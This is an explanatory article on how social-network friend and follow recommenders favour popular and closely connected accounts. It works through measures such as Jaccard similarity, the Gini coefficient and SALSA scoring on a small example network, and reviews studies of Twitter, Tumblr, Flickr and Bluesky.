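# How friend and follow recommendations favour popular and closely connected accounts

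## What do friend and follow recommenders do, and what counts as bias?

Social networks such as Facebook, LinkedIn and Tumblr suggest people to befriend or follow, under names like "People You May Know" and "Who to Follow". Researchers call this feature a link recommender because each friendship or follow is a link in a network of accounts. Most link recommenders search among the contacts of a user's contacts, and they tend to suggest accounts that already have many followers and share many contacts with the user. Researchers found that recommendations favoured popular accounts on both Tumblr and Twitter (now X). It is harder to say whether recommendations also make people's contacts less varied, partly because researchers have meant different things by the question.

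*A Survey of Link Recommendation for Social Networks* (Li, Fang and Sheng, 2015) formally defines the task as estimating the value of each potential link between unconnected accounts, ranking the links by value and recommending those at the top. The methods it surveys generally estimate the probability that a link will form, which is easier to estimate than its value. A suggestion that a user is likely to accept may still do the user little good, and part of the argument about bias comes from this difference.

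### What a user sees

Suppose Ana joins a photo-sharing site to post pictures of birds. She has no links yet, so the site has little information for choosing whom to recommend. Golder, Yardi and colleagues described this problem on Twitter, before it had a personalised recommender, in *A Structural Approach to Contact Recommendations in Online Social Networks*. Newcomers could look up people they already knew or browse a fixed list of popular accounts, such as Demi Moore and People Magazine, which was not tailored to their contacts.

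Tumblr gets round the problem by asking new users to pick topics they like, according to *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations* (Aiello and Barbieri, 2017). Once a user follows some blogs, Tumblr adds friend-of-friend recommendations, drawn from the contacts of the user's contacts. A panel beside the feed shows four recommended blogs, which may change each time the page reloads.

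Friend and follow recommenders usually collect candidates first and then rank them. *Building Near Realtime Contextual Recommendations for Active Communities on LinkedIn* (Raghavan, 2018) lists friends of friends as LinkedIn's basic source of candidates, and includes shared connections, schools and employers among the ranking signals.

A link is recommended if Ana follows an account because the site suggested it, and spontaneous if she finds the account herself. The two can be hard to tell apart. Aiello and Barbieri counted a Tumblr link as recommended when the user created it shortly after the suggestion appeared on screen, but some of those users may have been about to follow the blog anyway.

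### Friends, followers and interests

On Facebook, LinkedIn and the Russian network VK, two people are linked only if both agree. Raghavan therefore proposes judging "People You May Know" by the invitations that people accept. Counting the invitations sent would make the feature look better than it is. On Twitter, Tumblr, Flickr and Bluesky, one account can follow another without being followed back.

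This affects how unequal a network can become. Facebook capped each user at 5,000 connections, according to *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016). Twitter did not limit how many followers a user could have. In August 2012, more than 1,000 Twitter users had over a million followers each, and more than 25 had over ten million, according to *WTF* (Gupta, Goel and colleagues, 2013), the company's own description of "Who to Follow".

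Networks also differ in what the links are for. Snapchat's recommender is meant to help users find their real-life friends, according to *GiGL* (2025), a paper on the software behind it. Gupta and colleagues say most people on Twitter follow others out of shared interest, and prefer to call it an "interest graph". Aiello and Barbieri put Flickr and Tumblr in the same class and warn that their results might not carry over to networks of acquaintances like Facebook. The warning deserves some weight because a recommender for acquaintances is largely meant to find ties that already exist offline, so its suggestions can be fairly clearly right or wrong. In an interest network, the suggestion may be the only reason the tie forms.

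### How much of a network do recommenders build?

The best-known figure is that more than 50% of LinkedIn connections came from "People You May Know". It comes from a slide in LinkedIn's *(A Few) Key Lessons Learned Building Recommender Systems For Large-scale Social Networks* (2012), and the slide doesn't explain how it was calculated. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) still repeats the figure, citing a later LinkedIn web page.

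Su and colleagues explain that counting accepted suggestions can overstate or understate a recommender's effect. A user who clicks "Follow" might have followed the account anyway, while another might notice a suggestion but follow the account some other way. They instead compared total activity before and after Twitter introduced "Who to Follow" in 2010. New links rose from 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million, so the recommender's net contribution was a little under a fifth of the new total. This does not contradict LinkedIn's half, because the platforms differ and a net increase should be smaller than a count of clicks if many of the clicks replaced follows that would have happened anyway.

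Newer figures come from Bluesky, a Twitter-like network that in June 2024 introduced "starter packs", lists of up to 150 accounts that a user can follow with one click. In *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025) matched bursts of follows to the packs that probably produced them. By the end of 2024, packs had created 309 million links, about 20% of all follows on the network, and they accounted for up to 43% of follows in a single day. Both percentages are lower bounds, because the method misses people who followed only one or two accounts from a pack. But users put these lists together by hand, and *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) classes them as non-algorithmic recommendation. The figures therefore show how much suggestions can shape a young network, but they don't measure the effect of an algorithm.

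Studies of current algorithms mostly report relative gains. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes a two-week trial of a new ranking model on VK, whose friendship network has 194 million users and 28 billion links. Friend additions from recommendations rose by 16%, but the paper doesn't report what share of all new friendships came from recommendations. A fair guess for a mature platform is between a fifth and a half, though the evidence is thin and old.

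### The basic measures on a network of seven accounts

A few weeks after Ana joins, suppose her site has seven accounts and 12 follows.

| Account | Photographs | Follows | Followed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | birds | Ben, Cara, Dan | nobody |
| Ben | birds | Cara, Eve | Ana, Cara |
| Cara | birds | Ben, Eve | Ana, Ben, Eve |
| Dan | streets | Eve, Finn | Ana, Finn |
| Eve | birds | Cara | Ben, Cara, Dan, Gia |
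| Finn | streets | Dan | Dan |
| Gia | streets | Eve | nobody |

An account's *in-degree* is the number of accounts that follow it, and its *out-degree* is the number it follows. Eve has in-degree 4 and out-degree 1. Ana has in-degree 0 and out-degree 3.

Ana's *ego-network* consists of the accounts she follows and the links among them, excluding her own links to those accounts. It contains Ben, Cara and Dan, plus the two follows between Ben and Cara. Dan has no link to either of them, so the ego-network has two separate pieces.

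In a follow network, the *common neighbours* of a user and a candidate are the accounts that the user follows and that follow the candidate. Ana follows Ben, Cara and Dan, who all follow Eve, so Ana and Eve have three common neighbours. Ana and Finn have one (Dan), and Ana and Gia have none.

*Jaccard similarity* divides the number of common neighbours by the total number of different accounts in two sets: the accounts Ana follows and the accounts that follow the candidate. For Eve, the two sets together contain Ben, Cara, Dan and Gia, and three of those four are common neighbours, so the similarity is 3/4, or 0.75. For Finn it is 1/3. If Eve had 100 followers, including Ana's three contacts, she would still have three common neighbours with Ana, but the Jaccard similarity would drop to 0.03. So the two measures of *structural overlap*, the extent to which two accounts share contacts, can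 give very different results for celebrities.

*Triadic closure* happens when two accounts that already share a contact form a link. If Ana follows Eve, the new link completes three triangles, one through each contact they share. Following Finn would complete one, and following Gia would complete none.

*Homophily* is the tendency of people to link to others in their own group. Zhang and colleagues measure it as the share of a group's links that stay inside the group minus the group's share of the population. They use mutual links, but the measure also works for follows. The four bird photographers make eight follows, seven of them to other bird photographers, so their homophily is 7/8 − 4/7, or about 0.30. For the three street photographers, it is 2/4 − 3/7, or about 0.07.

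The *Gini coefficient* measures how unequally the followers are spread. With the $n$ accounts sorted from lowest in-degree to highest, and $d_i$ the in-degree of the account in position $i$,

$$G = \frac{2\sum_i i\,d_i}{n\sum_i d_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

The sorted in-degrees here are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first sum is 67 and the second is 12, so $G = 134/84 - 8/7$, or about 0.45. If all in-degrees were equal, $G$ would be 0. If one account had all 12 followers, $G$ would be 6/7, the maximum for seven accounts. This maximum approaches 1 as the network grows.

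### Biased compared with what?

Suppose the site suggests accounts to Ana by picking one of her contacts at random, then picking a random account that contact follows, and trying again if Ana already follows that account. It would suggest Eve 75% of the time and Finn 25% of the time, and would never suggest Gia.

Whether this recommender is biased towards Eve, the most popular account, depends on the standard. If exposure should be equal, it is biased, because Eve, Finn and Gia should each get a third. If exposure should be proportional to followers, Eve should get 80%, since she has four followers, Finn has one and Gia has none. She actually gets slightly less than that.

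Another standard is whom people would follow without suggestions. The recommender increases Eve's share of Ana's next follows among the three if that share would otherwise have been 60%, but reduces it if it would have been 90%. Recommendations can also be judged by what people value in hindsight. If, a year later, Ana would most have valued finding Gia, a recommender that never shows her Gia has failed her, regardless of the other comparisons.

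*Popularity bias* is a recommender's tendency to direct more links to accounts with high in-degree than a stated baseline would. The choice of baseline can change whether a recommender counts as biased. Su and colleagues found that Twitter recommended accounts roughly in proportion to their followers, which is close to neutral if the baseline is follower count. But the most popular accounts had been growing more slowly than that on their own, so the same recommender was biased towards them if the baseline is that earlier growth.

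None of the four baselines is obviously right. Equal exposure has some appeal for newcomers, and LinkedIn has moved slightly towards it. VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm* describes changes meant to "level the playing field" for members with fewer connections. But strictly equal exposure would mean suggesting dormant accounts as often as active ones. Exposure in proportion to followers treats the existing inequality as neutral, however it arose.

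The unprompted baseline is the natural choice for measuring what a recommender causes, and most of the evidence on Tumblr and Twitter uses some version of it. But nobody can observe a platform with and without its recommender at the same time. Comparing the network with its own past is no substitute, because it can give the opposite answer. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work by Rediet Abebe and others in which closing triangles reduces segregation relative to the starting network but can increase it relative to a network that grew by random links. A platform without a recommender also isn't necessarily fairer. Su and colleagues suggest that people might turn to generic lists of whom to follow, which could concentrate attention even more.

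What users would value on reflection is arguably the most important baseline, and it is the hardest to measure. Gupta and colleagues say that the rate at which users accept suggestions does not measure their quality, because some follows are worth more than others. Twitter therefore also tracked how much users engaged with an account after following it. This is an improvement, but engagement is still only a rough guide to what users would value on reflection. Users can also benefit from connections outside their closest circle. In a study of more than 20 million LinkedIn users, summarised in the University of Technology Sydney's *LinkedIn study shows the best connections for finding a job*, the most useful contacts for getting a new job were acquaintances with about ten friends in common.

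### Three outcomes that people run together

Even with an agreed baseline, a claim that recommendations make a network "less diverse" could mean at least three things.

Bias could mean that followers become more concentrated on a few accounts, which the Gini coefficient measures. If Ana follows Eve, the coefficient on her site rises from 0.45 to 0.48, but if she follows Finn instead, it falls to 0.40.

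Bias could mean that one person's contacts become more alike or more closely linked. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (Su, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) uses "structural diversity" for the variety among a person's contacts, judged by the links between them. If Ana followed Eve, her ego-network would become a single piece, because Ben, Cara and Dan all follow Eve. Following Finn would leave it in two pieces, and following Gia would add a third.

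It could also mean that different people end up choosing the same accounts, which is separate from how varied each person's contacts are. If everyone followed the same 20 celebrities from unrelated fields, each person's contacts would be varied, but everyone's lists would be identical. If everyone followed only members of their own close-knit club, each person's contacts would be similar to one another, but the lists would differ between clubs.

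This confusion also appears in the research literature. Zhang and colleagues summarise the Flickr and Tumblr study as finding recommended links "more diverse and less biased towards popular users". In that study, Aiello and Barbieri found that recommendations made different users' choices more varied, but that recommended links went to more popular accounts than spontaneous links did. The two findings are compatible. Suppose 100 members of a birdwatching club would all have followed the club's own small account next without recommendations, but a recommender sends half of them to one celebrity and half to another. The members' choices are now more varied, and all their new follows go to celebrities instead of the small account.

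## How do people choose contacts without a recommender?

To tell what a recommender changes, researchers need to know whom people follow without one. Researchers usually explain a new link by popularity, shared contacts, reciprocation or similarity. Many links fit more than one explanation, and popularity and shared contacts are especially hard to separate.

### Four explanations for a new link

In *preferential attachment*, an account gains links in proportion to the number it already has. A more general version lets the pull of popularity be weaker or stronger than that. The probability that a user chooses account $j$, which has in-degree $d_j$, is

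$$P(j) = \frac{d_j^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\ell} d_{\ell}^{\alpha}}$$

where the sum covers every account the user could follow. Suppose Ana is choosing among Eve (four followers), Finn (one) and Gia (none). If the exponent $\alpha$ is 1, she picks Eve 80% of the time. If it is 2, Eve's share rises to 94%, and if it is 0.5, it falls to 67%. She never picks Gia, which is awkward for the theory because every account starts with no followers.

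Under triadic closure, Ana finds new accounts through the ones she already follows. In the simplest version, she picks at random among her contacts' contacts, so Eve and Finn each have a 50% chance. *Local network growth* (2026) explains that a network fills up with tightly knit groups if most new links close triangles. Real social networks have many such groups, more than preferential attachment produces by itself.

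Reciprocation means following someone back. It was common on the early Flickr, where users returned about 60% of follows.

Homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people, is easy to overestimate if you look only at the finished network. In *Link creation and information spreading over social and communication ties*, Aiello, Barrat and colleagues (2012) studied aNobii, a site for book lovers. Its users tended to link to people who were close to them in the network, lived nearby and had similar interests. But users' profiles also became more alike as soon as they linked, so some of the similarity between connected users was a result of the link rather than a cause of it.

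### Popular accounts are also friends of friends

Eve has four followers, and Ana already follows three of them. Popular accounts often have several followers among the people a user already follows. A user who explores contacts' contacts without looking at follower counts still comes across popular accounts more often, because more links lead to them. Counting common neighbours also favours popular accounts. *Statistical Complexity of Heterogeneous Geometric Networks* (2023) describes this count as Jaccard similarity without the correction for size, so a high score can reflect popularity, similarity or both.

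The reverse confusion is also possible, because someone who simply follows popular accounts will close many triangles by accident. In *Evolution of an Online Social Aggregation Network*, Garg, Gupta and colleagues (2009) estimated how many on FriendFeed, a site that gathered people's posts from services such as Twitter and Flickr. For users who had made new links to established accounts, they simulated different choices, with each account's chance of being picked proportional to its number of followers. In the simulation, 47% of the links closed a triangle, compared with 82% of the real links. Popularity could therefore explain much of the triangle closing on FriendFeed, but far from all of it.

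The best attempt to separate the two comes from Overgoor, Benson and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to Grow a Graph*. They treat each new follow as a choice from a menu, a method economists use to study how people choose products or colleges. Each account $j$ on the menu gets a score,

$$u_j = \alpha \log d_j + \beta F_j + \rho R_j$$

where $F_j$ is 1 if the account is a friend of a friend and 0 otherwise, and $R_j$ is 1 if it already follows the user. The probability of choosing the account is proportional to $e^{u_j}$. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are zero, this is the preferential attachment formula again. Fitting all three numbers together shows how much popularity matters between accounts that are equally close to the user.

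Overgoor and colleagues showed that leaving friends of friends out of a model can overstate preferential attachment, the tendency to choose accounts that are already popular. They generated an artificial network in which half the links went to random friends of friends and follower counts played no part. Using a model that allowed only for preferential attachment and random choice, they estimated that about 45% of the links came from preferential attachment. They also found that the spread of follower counts in a finished network is a poor guide to how it grew, because linking to friends of friends can produce much the same spread as a preference for popular accounts.

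Overgoor and colleagues then studied real follows on Flickr, using daily crawls made between October 2006 and May 2007. Mislove, Koppula and colleagues had already found signs of both preferential attachment and triadic closure on the site in *Growth of the flickr social network* (2008). For each of 20,000 new follows, Overgoor and colleagues compared the chosen account with 24 others drawn at random from those the user could have followed.

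| Factors in the model, besides reciprocation | Popularity exponent $\alpha$ | Advantage of a friend of a friend | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers only | 1.149 | not included | 75.8% |
| Friend of a friend only | not included | 455 times | 72.2% |
| Both | 0.715 | 52 times | 85.3% |

(The advantage is $e^{\beta}$, the factor by which being a friend of a friend multiplies an account's odds of being chosen over an otherwise identical account.)

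When the model includes only follower counts, an account with ten times the followers is 14 times as likely to be chosen, so popularity seems to have a more than proportional effect. When the model also accounts for friends of friends, the figure drops to about five. Popularity still matters, since leaving it out makes the predictions clearly worse, but much of its apparent effect came from popular accounts being more likely to be friends of friends.

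The exponent fell again, to 0.536, when the researchers replaced the yes-or-no measure of closeness with the number of steps between user and account. A finer measure might lower it further, so 0.715 is better read as a rough figure than as a constant of human behaviour. An exponent below 1 matters for the choice of baseline, because a recommender that gave equally close accounts exposure in proportion to their followers would favour popular accounts more than these Flickr users did.

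Other things being equal, users were more likely to choose accounts with no followers than accounts with one, although under preferential attachment accounts with no followers would have no chance of being chosen. Newcomers may have some special appeal, perhaps because friends who have just joined look each other up. The result could also be an artefact of the crawl, which found accounts by following links and so missed any it had no path to. Overgoor and colleagues call all their estimates descriptive, not causal.

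### How personal networks grew on Flickr and Tumblr

Aiello and Barbieri studied how a person's choice of contacts changes over time. Their Tumblr sample, taken in October 2015, contains nearly 7 billion follows among 130 million public blogs over about eight years. Their Flickr sample covers nearly 40 million public profiles and more than 500 million links over about 12 years, ending in March 2016. Every link has a timestamp, so they could rebuild each user's ego-network one contact at a time.

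Users did much of their following early and in bursts. Aiello and Barbieri grouped follows into a batch, which ended when 25 minutes passed without another follow. The average batch was 2.18 accounts on Flickr and 2.67 on Tumblr, and the median wait between batches was about two weeks on Flickr and 12 days on Tumblr. Batches were larger at first and settled at around two accounts after the first month. A typical ego-network took its main shape within that month and the first 50 to 100 links.

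The kind of account people chose also changed as their ego-networks grew. Early choices tended to be popular, but the average in-degree of new contacts fell over time, while the number of neighbours they shared with the user rose. Aiello and Barbieri conclude that people follow popular accounts first and friends of friends later. The first part of this conclusion is better supported than the second, because someone who follows 500 accounts will have more common neighbours with almost anybody than someone who follows five, whatever their taste in contacts. Jaccard similarity, which partly corrects for this, rose only while ego-networks had between 100 and 1,000 members and fell otherwise.

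People also tended to explore one community at a time. A Flickr user might follow relatives first and then members of a photography club. To test this, Aiello and Barbieri divided each finished ego-network into communities, numbered them by when the user typically joined them, and checked whether the contacts arrived in that order. The score is 1 for perfect order and falls with every pair that arrives out of order. If three contacts from community 1 and one from community 2 arrive in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, then one of the six pairs is out of order and the score is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Real scores were at least double those for the same contacts in shuffled order. The method assigns each contact to a single community and fixes the boundaries at the end, so it can't capture someone who belongs to both the family and the club.

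As an ego-network grew, the average distance between its members (the number of links between two of them) rose quickly, dipped slightly and then settled. It stopped rising at about 140 contacts on Flickr and 190 on Tumblr. In whole social networks, by contrast, distances typically shrink as the network grows. Only very active users reach the larger sizes, which can make these averages misleading, but the pattern on Tumblr was similar when Aiello and Barbieri kept only ego-networks that eventually reached 1,000 members.

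They suggest that the turning point might reflect a limit proposed by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar on how many relationships people can keep up, which they put at roughly 150 to 200. On this view, users who reach the limit stop looking for contacts far from their existing circles. This is speculation. Following a photographer takes much less effort than keeping up a friendship, and the data don't measure effort. The average Flickr user in the sample followed only 21 accounts, so most never came near the supposed limit. Another possible explanation is that the number of links inside an ego-network grew by a factor of about 3.7 each time its membership doubled, and extra links create shortcuts whether or not users have reached a limit.

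### Differences between sites and between users

The balance between these habits varies by site. Brandt and Leskovec (2014), in *Status and Friendship*, compared Twitter, Flickr, Yahoo! Answers, the art-sharing site DeviantArt and the link-sharing site Delicious. On DeviantArt, users with few followers linked to users with many, and people followed back less as they became more popular. On Flickr, popular users tended to follow back, and users with few followers were usually followed back. Twitter fell between the two.

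Brandt and Leskovec reproduced much of this with a simple model. A user either closes a triangle, by following a friend of a friend, or picks an account at random and sometimes moves on to one that account follows. The chosen account follows back with a fixed probability. Triangle closing was frequent on both Flickr and Twitter, but on Flickr frequent following back turned it into tight clusters of friends, while on Twitter it produced a network organised around status. Flickr's numbers are therefore an unreliable baseline for Twitter.

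People also discover accounts through what they read. *The Role of Information Diffusion in the Evolution of Social Networks* (Weng, Ratkiewicz and colleagues, 2013) studied the first year of Yahoo! Meme, a Twitter-like service on which users could see who had originally written a reposted message. Almost 85% of new links closed a triangle, and about a fifth went to the original author of a repost the user had seen. These two groups overlapped heavily. In a model that divided the overlap between the explanations, closing triangles accounted for 71% of links, reposts for 12% and random choice for the rest. Among the accounts they found through reposts, users tended to follow those whose messages they had seen most often, so frequent posters had an advantage that can't be seen from follower counts alone.

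Users differed widely in how they found contacts. Of the roughly 46,000 Yahoo! Meme users who followed at least 20 accounts, 28% found nearly all their contacts through triadic closure. Another 10% made about half their links through reposts, and these users tended to be more popular and more active.

The order in Aiello and Barbieri's Flickr and Tumblr data, with popular accounts first and friends of friends later, does not hold on every platform. Weng and colleagues found that triadic closure was strongest while people followed fewer than about 75 accounts, and that reposts became more important after that. On FriendFeed, newer users favoured popular accounts slightly more than older users did when following someone established (an exponent of 1.1 against 1.0, with 50 days as the dividing line). When newer users followed other newcomers, popularity mattered much less and common interests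 seem to have mattered more. Where both accounts were under ten days old, 84% of linked pairs used a common outside service, compared with 49% for randomly chosen accounts.

### Why later "spontaneous" links are not pure

FriendFeed suggested famous bloggers and active users to people as they joined. Newcomers may therefore have followed popular accounts partly because the site suggested them, and Garg and colleagues could not separate this effect from the newcomers' own preferences.

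Aiello and Barbieri could not fully separate recommended links from spontaneous ones in the larger datasets either. Flickr had a contact recommender, but they had no access to its records. On Tumblr they could identify recommended links only from January 2015, so their account of how ego-networks grew mixes the two kinds. The mixture probably matters, because links that closed triangles increased sharply on Tumblr between 2012 and 2013, after the site launched a new recommender in October 2012.

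Older data can help show how people choose contacts without a recommender. Arastuie and Xu (2017), in *Personalized Degrees*, split a record of Facebook friendships in New Orleans at about March 2008, when "People You May Know" appeared, because only the earlier links were likely to have formed without recommendations. Both before and after the feature appeared, a shared contact was more likely to lead to a new friendship if that contact knew many of the user's other friends. The Flickr crawl that Overgoor and colleagues used ended almost a year before March 2008, so it is probably closer to unprompted behaviour than any data from the 2010s, but it covers a much smaller site and an earlier generation of users.

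Even a perfect log of clicks would not show which links people would have formed in later years without recommendations. Suppose Ana followed Dan only because the site suggested him, and Dan is her only contact who follows Finn. If she later finds Finn through Dan and follows him, the log will record the link as spontaneous, even though it would not have existed without the earlier suggestion. Recommendations also add to follower counts, which may influence people who never look at the suggestions.

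Comparing recommended links with spontaneous ones can understate or overstate the recommender's influence. If past suggestions have steered people towards popular accounts, today's spontaneous links will resemble recommended ones and the recommender's influence will look too small. But if people use the suggestion panel to follow popular accounts they would have followed anyway, the remaining spontaneous links will go to less popular accounts than they would have without the panel, and the recommender will look more biased than it is.

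## Why do friend-of-friend algorithms favour popular and overlapping accounts?

A friend-of-friend recommender automatically searches the contacts of a user's contacts. More links lead to popular accounts, so the recommender tends to favour them even if nobody designs it to. It also favours overlap, because every account it finds this way shares at least one contact with the user. How strong the two tendencies are depends on how a site scores the accounts it finds and how many it shows.

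### From contacts' contacts to a short list

The simplest friend-of-friend algorithm fits in a short program, like the one in Social Media Ethics Automation's *Demo*, a textbook exercise for Bluesky. The program goes through the accounts a user follows, lists everyone those accounts follow, and sorts the list by how many times each account comes up. For example, Ana follows Ben, Cara and Dan. All three follow Eve, so she comes up three times, while Ben, Cara and Finn come up once each. A site would remove Ben and Cara, because Ana already follows them, and show her Eve and then Finn.

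This count is the number of common neighbours. According to Li and colleagues, major social networks commonly use it for recommendations, and users know it as "mutual friend" on Facebook or "shared connection" on LinkedIn.

Larger systems similarly gather candidates, score them, filter out unsuitable ones and show a few. They also look beyond friends of friends. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, has four sources of candidates, according to a copy of its code hosted by libreCMC: friends of friends, similar profiles, a list in the server's settings and a global list. Each can supply up to 40 accounts.

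### How Twitter built "Who to Follow"

Twitter's system is the best documented. Gupta and colleagues explain that listing every account two steps away is very inefficient, because some users follow enormous numbers of accounts and even one such contact can make the list far longer. Twitter instead sampled the network with random walks. Each walk starts at the user, repeatedly moves to a random account that the current account follows, and sometimes jumps back to the start. The roughly 500 accounts visited most often form what Twitter called the user's "circle of trust". This circle can include accounts the user doesn't follow, and it already favours popular ones.

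Twitter then built a two-sided network, with the circle on one side and the accounts its members follow on the other. It scored both sides with SALSA, an algorithm from web search. Each circle member divides its score equally among the accounts it follows, and each of those accounts then divides what it received equally among the circle members who follow it. After several rounds, Twitter suggested the highest-scoring accounts on the second side.

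If Ana's circle were just Ben, Cara and Dan, each would start with a third of the total score. Each follows two accounts, so a sixth of the total would pass along every link. Eve would receive three-sixths, while Ben, Cara and Finn would receive one-sixth each. Passing these scores back would give Ben, Cara and Dan a third each again, so further rounds would change nothing. Eve would finish with three times Finn's score, as in the simple count.

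If the two-sided network is connected, SALSA's scores eventually settle in proportion to the number of circle members who follow each candidate. SALSA then amounts to counting common neighbours, with the circle of trust in place of the user's direct contacts. Gupta and colleagues mention only "multiple iterations", so Twitter may have stopped before the scores settled, in which case the scores would also depend on their starting values.

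Twitter's standard system blended results from about 20 algorithms, so no single formula describes what users saw. One algorithm, "most common neighbors", ranked candidates by the number of two-step paths from the user. Another suggested only accounts that already followed the user and had a follower among the user's contacts, which probably helped less popular accounts. Twitter was also building a replacement that gathered a broad set of candidates and then rescored them with a model trained to predict new links.

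The recommendation panel usually showed users only three accounts at a time and often named the users' contacts who followed those accounts, according to Su and colleagues. The panel's small size matters for popularity bias because an account that ranks fourth for everyone gets far less attention than one that ranks third.

### What the published code adds

In March 2023 Twitter published part of its recommendation code. It includes a request named "WtfTwoHop", where "Wtf" stands for "Who to Follow". Given a user and a list of candidates, the code looks up which of the user's contacts follow each candidate, and how many do. So Twitter still had a tool for counting common neighbours more than 12 years after it launched Who to Follow.

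The code doesn't show how much this count affects the final order. According to X's help page, *Account Recommendations*, the system combines candidates from several sources, taking into account how well each source has performed, then ranks them by how likely the user is to follow each account and engage with it positively. The page's table of signals lists follows only under ranking, while address books, location, language, likes, reposts, mentions and profile views appear under both finding and ranking candidates. Friend-of-friend search may therefore matter less than it did in 2013, although, according to the page, suggestions may also depend on whom a user follows.

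The filters use posting activity, time since the last login and a "health" label that marks, for example, adult content. Removing inactive accounts is sensible, but it probably removes more small accounts than large ones.

In its overview of the code, X describes a follow-recommendation service that suggests accounts to follow and also supplies posts from those accounts to the main feed. Users can therefore see a suggested account's posts before they follow it. According to Twitter's list of signals, the service also uses past follows as training data, so it can learn from earlier choices as well as count shared contacts. X released newer code in January 2026, but PPC Land (2026) describes it as the code behind the "For You" feed, so the 2023 release is probably still the better guide to account suggestions.

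### Why a two-step walk finds popular accounts

Su and colleagues worked out how often a simple friend-of-friend recommender would suggest each account. Their recommender picks a random account that the user follows, then suggests a random account that the first one follows.

They analysed it on a random network in which every account keeps its in-degree and out-degree, but the links are otherwise shuffled. To build one, cut every follow into an outgoing half and an incoming half, then join outgoing halves to incoming halves at random. Eve would still have four followers and follow one account, but chance would decide which ones. If every account follows at least one other, the probability that user $i$ receives a suggestion to follow $j$ is

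$$P(i \to j) = \frac{d_j}{m}\,(1-\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i = \frac{d_i/k_i}{m-1}$$

Here $d_j$ is the candidate's in-degree, $m$ is the number of links in the network, and $d_i$ and $k_i$ are the user's own in-degree and out-degree. The correction $\varepsilon_i$ is tiny in a large network, so the probability is very close to $d_j/m$, and an account with twice as many followers is suggested about twice as often.

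The walk's first step goes to one of the user's contacts. Its second step follows one of that contact's outgoing half-links, which the shuffle has joined to a random incoming half-link. The candidate has $d_j$ of the network's $m$ incoming half-links, so the walk lands on the candidate with probability about $d_j/m$, whichever contact it passed through.

The first step uses up one incoming half, which leaves $m-1$, and that half may have been one of the candidate's own. These two effects cancel exactly when averaged over all possible first steps. The correction $\varepsilon_i$ accounts for a separate possibility, that the shuffle links an account to itself and the walk then takes the same link twice.

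For example, a random network of 100,000 accounts that each follow 50 others has 5 million links. A walk along these links lands on an account with 10,000 followers 0.2% of the time and on an account with 100 followers 0.002% of the time. If the site draws three suggestions this way for every user, or 300,000 in total, the large account would be suggested about 600 times and the small one about six times, which is 0.06 suggestions per follower for both.

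The theorem therefore explains why popular accounts appear more often, but it doesn't show that their exposure is more than proportional to their follower counts. Proportional exposure can still favour them if they would otherwise have grown less than proportionally, as they did on Twitter.

The model also lets the recommender suggest the user's existing contacts, or even the user themselves. Su and colleagues argue that this matters little, because people usually have far more contacts of contacts than direct contacts. A real site would filter these suggestions out.

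### Common neighbours also measure popularity

The same reasoning applies to counts of common neighbours. In the random network, user $i$ follows a given account $\ell$ with probability of about $k_i d_\ell/m$, and $\ell$ follows candidate $j$ with probability of about $k_\ell d_j/m$. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible $\ell$ gives the expected number of common neighbours,

$$E[C_{ij}] \approx k_i\, d_j\, \frac{\sum_{\ell} d_\ell k_\ell}{m^2}$$

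For a given user, everything on the right-hand side except $d_j$ is the same for every candidate. The expected overlap therefore rises in proportion to the candidate's number of followers, even though links in this network are random. The approximation works as long as the individual probabilities are small.

If everyone follows the same number of accounts, the formula reduces to $k_i d_j/n$, where $n$ is the number of accounts. In the network of 100,000 accounts, one in ten follows the account with 10,000 followers, so a user with 50 contacts can expect about five of them to follow it. The expected number for the account with 100 followers is 0.05. A user can easily share five contacts with the larger account by chance, but even one shared contact with the smaller account is some evidence of a real connection.

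Popular accounts gain an even larger advantage if a site ranks candidates by common neighbours instead of drawing them at random. If one account has 10,000 followers and another in the same network has 5,000, random two-step walks would end at the larger one twice as often. But about three-quarters of users would share more contacts with the larger account, about one in eight would share more with the smaller, and the rest would be tied. Ranking by overlap would therefore put the larger account ahead about six times as often as the smaller. Showing only the top few accounts would widen the gap further if many popular accounts compete for those places.

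Twitter's own data don't show such an effect. Su and colleagues analysed the suggestions Twitter showed in one week of October 2015, grouping accounts by follower count, from fewer than ten to more than ten million. Suggestions per follower differed by at most a factor of two between groups, and the most popular accounts were suggested less often per follower than less popular ones. They think this was because Twitter deliberately gave popular accounts less weight to increase diversity. The near-proportional result fits the theorem, but Twitter's adjustments may explain it as much as two-step walks do.

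### How scoring rules rank the same two accounts

The choice of score can determine whether a user is shown a popular account or a small one. Suppose a user follows 50 accounts. One candidate has 10,000 followers, including 40 of those 50 accounts, while another has 100 followers, including ten of the 50.

| Score | Popular account | Small account | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 40 | 10 | Popular |
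| Preferential attachment (user's contacts × candidate's followers) | 500,000 | 5,000 | Popular |
| Adamic–Adar | 7.5 | 1.9 | Popular |
| Chance that a two-step walk lands there | 0.4% | 0.1% | Popular |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.004 | 0.071 | Small |
| Common neighbours compared with chance | 8 times | 200 times | Small |

(For Adamic–Adar and the walk, each common neighbour has 200 contacts and follows all of them. The last row uses the network of 100,000 accounts.)

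Suppose a user has 50 connections, 40 of whom follow a popular account with 10,000 followers and 10 of whom follow a small account with 100. Counting common neighbours ranks the popular account first, by 40 to 10. Jaccard similarity ranks the small account first, because the popular account's many other followers lower its score. The popular account scores 40/(50 + 10,000 − 40), or about 0.004, and the small account scores 10/(50 + 100 − 10), or about 0.071. Comparing each overlap with the one expected by chance also ranks the small account first.

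Jaccard similarity favours obscure accounts. Even if all 50 of the user's contacts followed the popular account, its score would be only 0.005. A new account whose single follower is one of the user's contacts would score 1/50, or 0.02, and so rank higher, though few people would think one shared contact a better reason for a suggestion than 50. In the Flickr data, people preferred popular accounts to some extent even among friends of friends, so removing the influence of popularity altogether would probably make suggestions less accurate.

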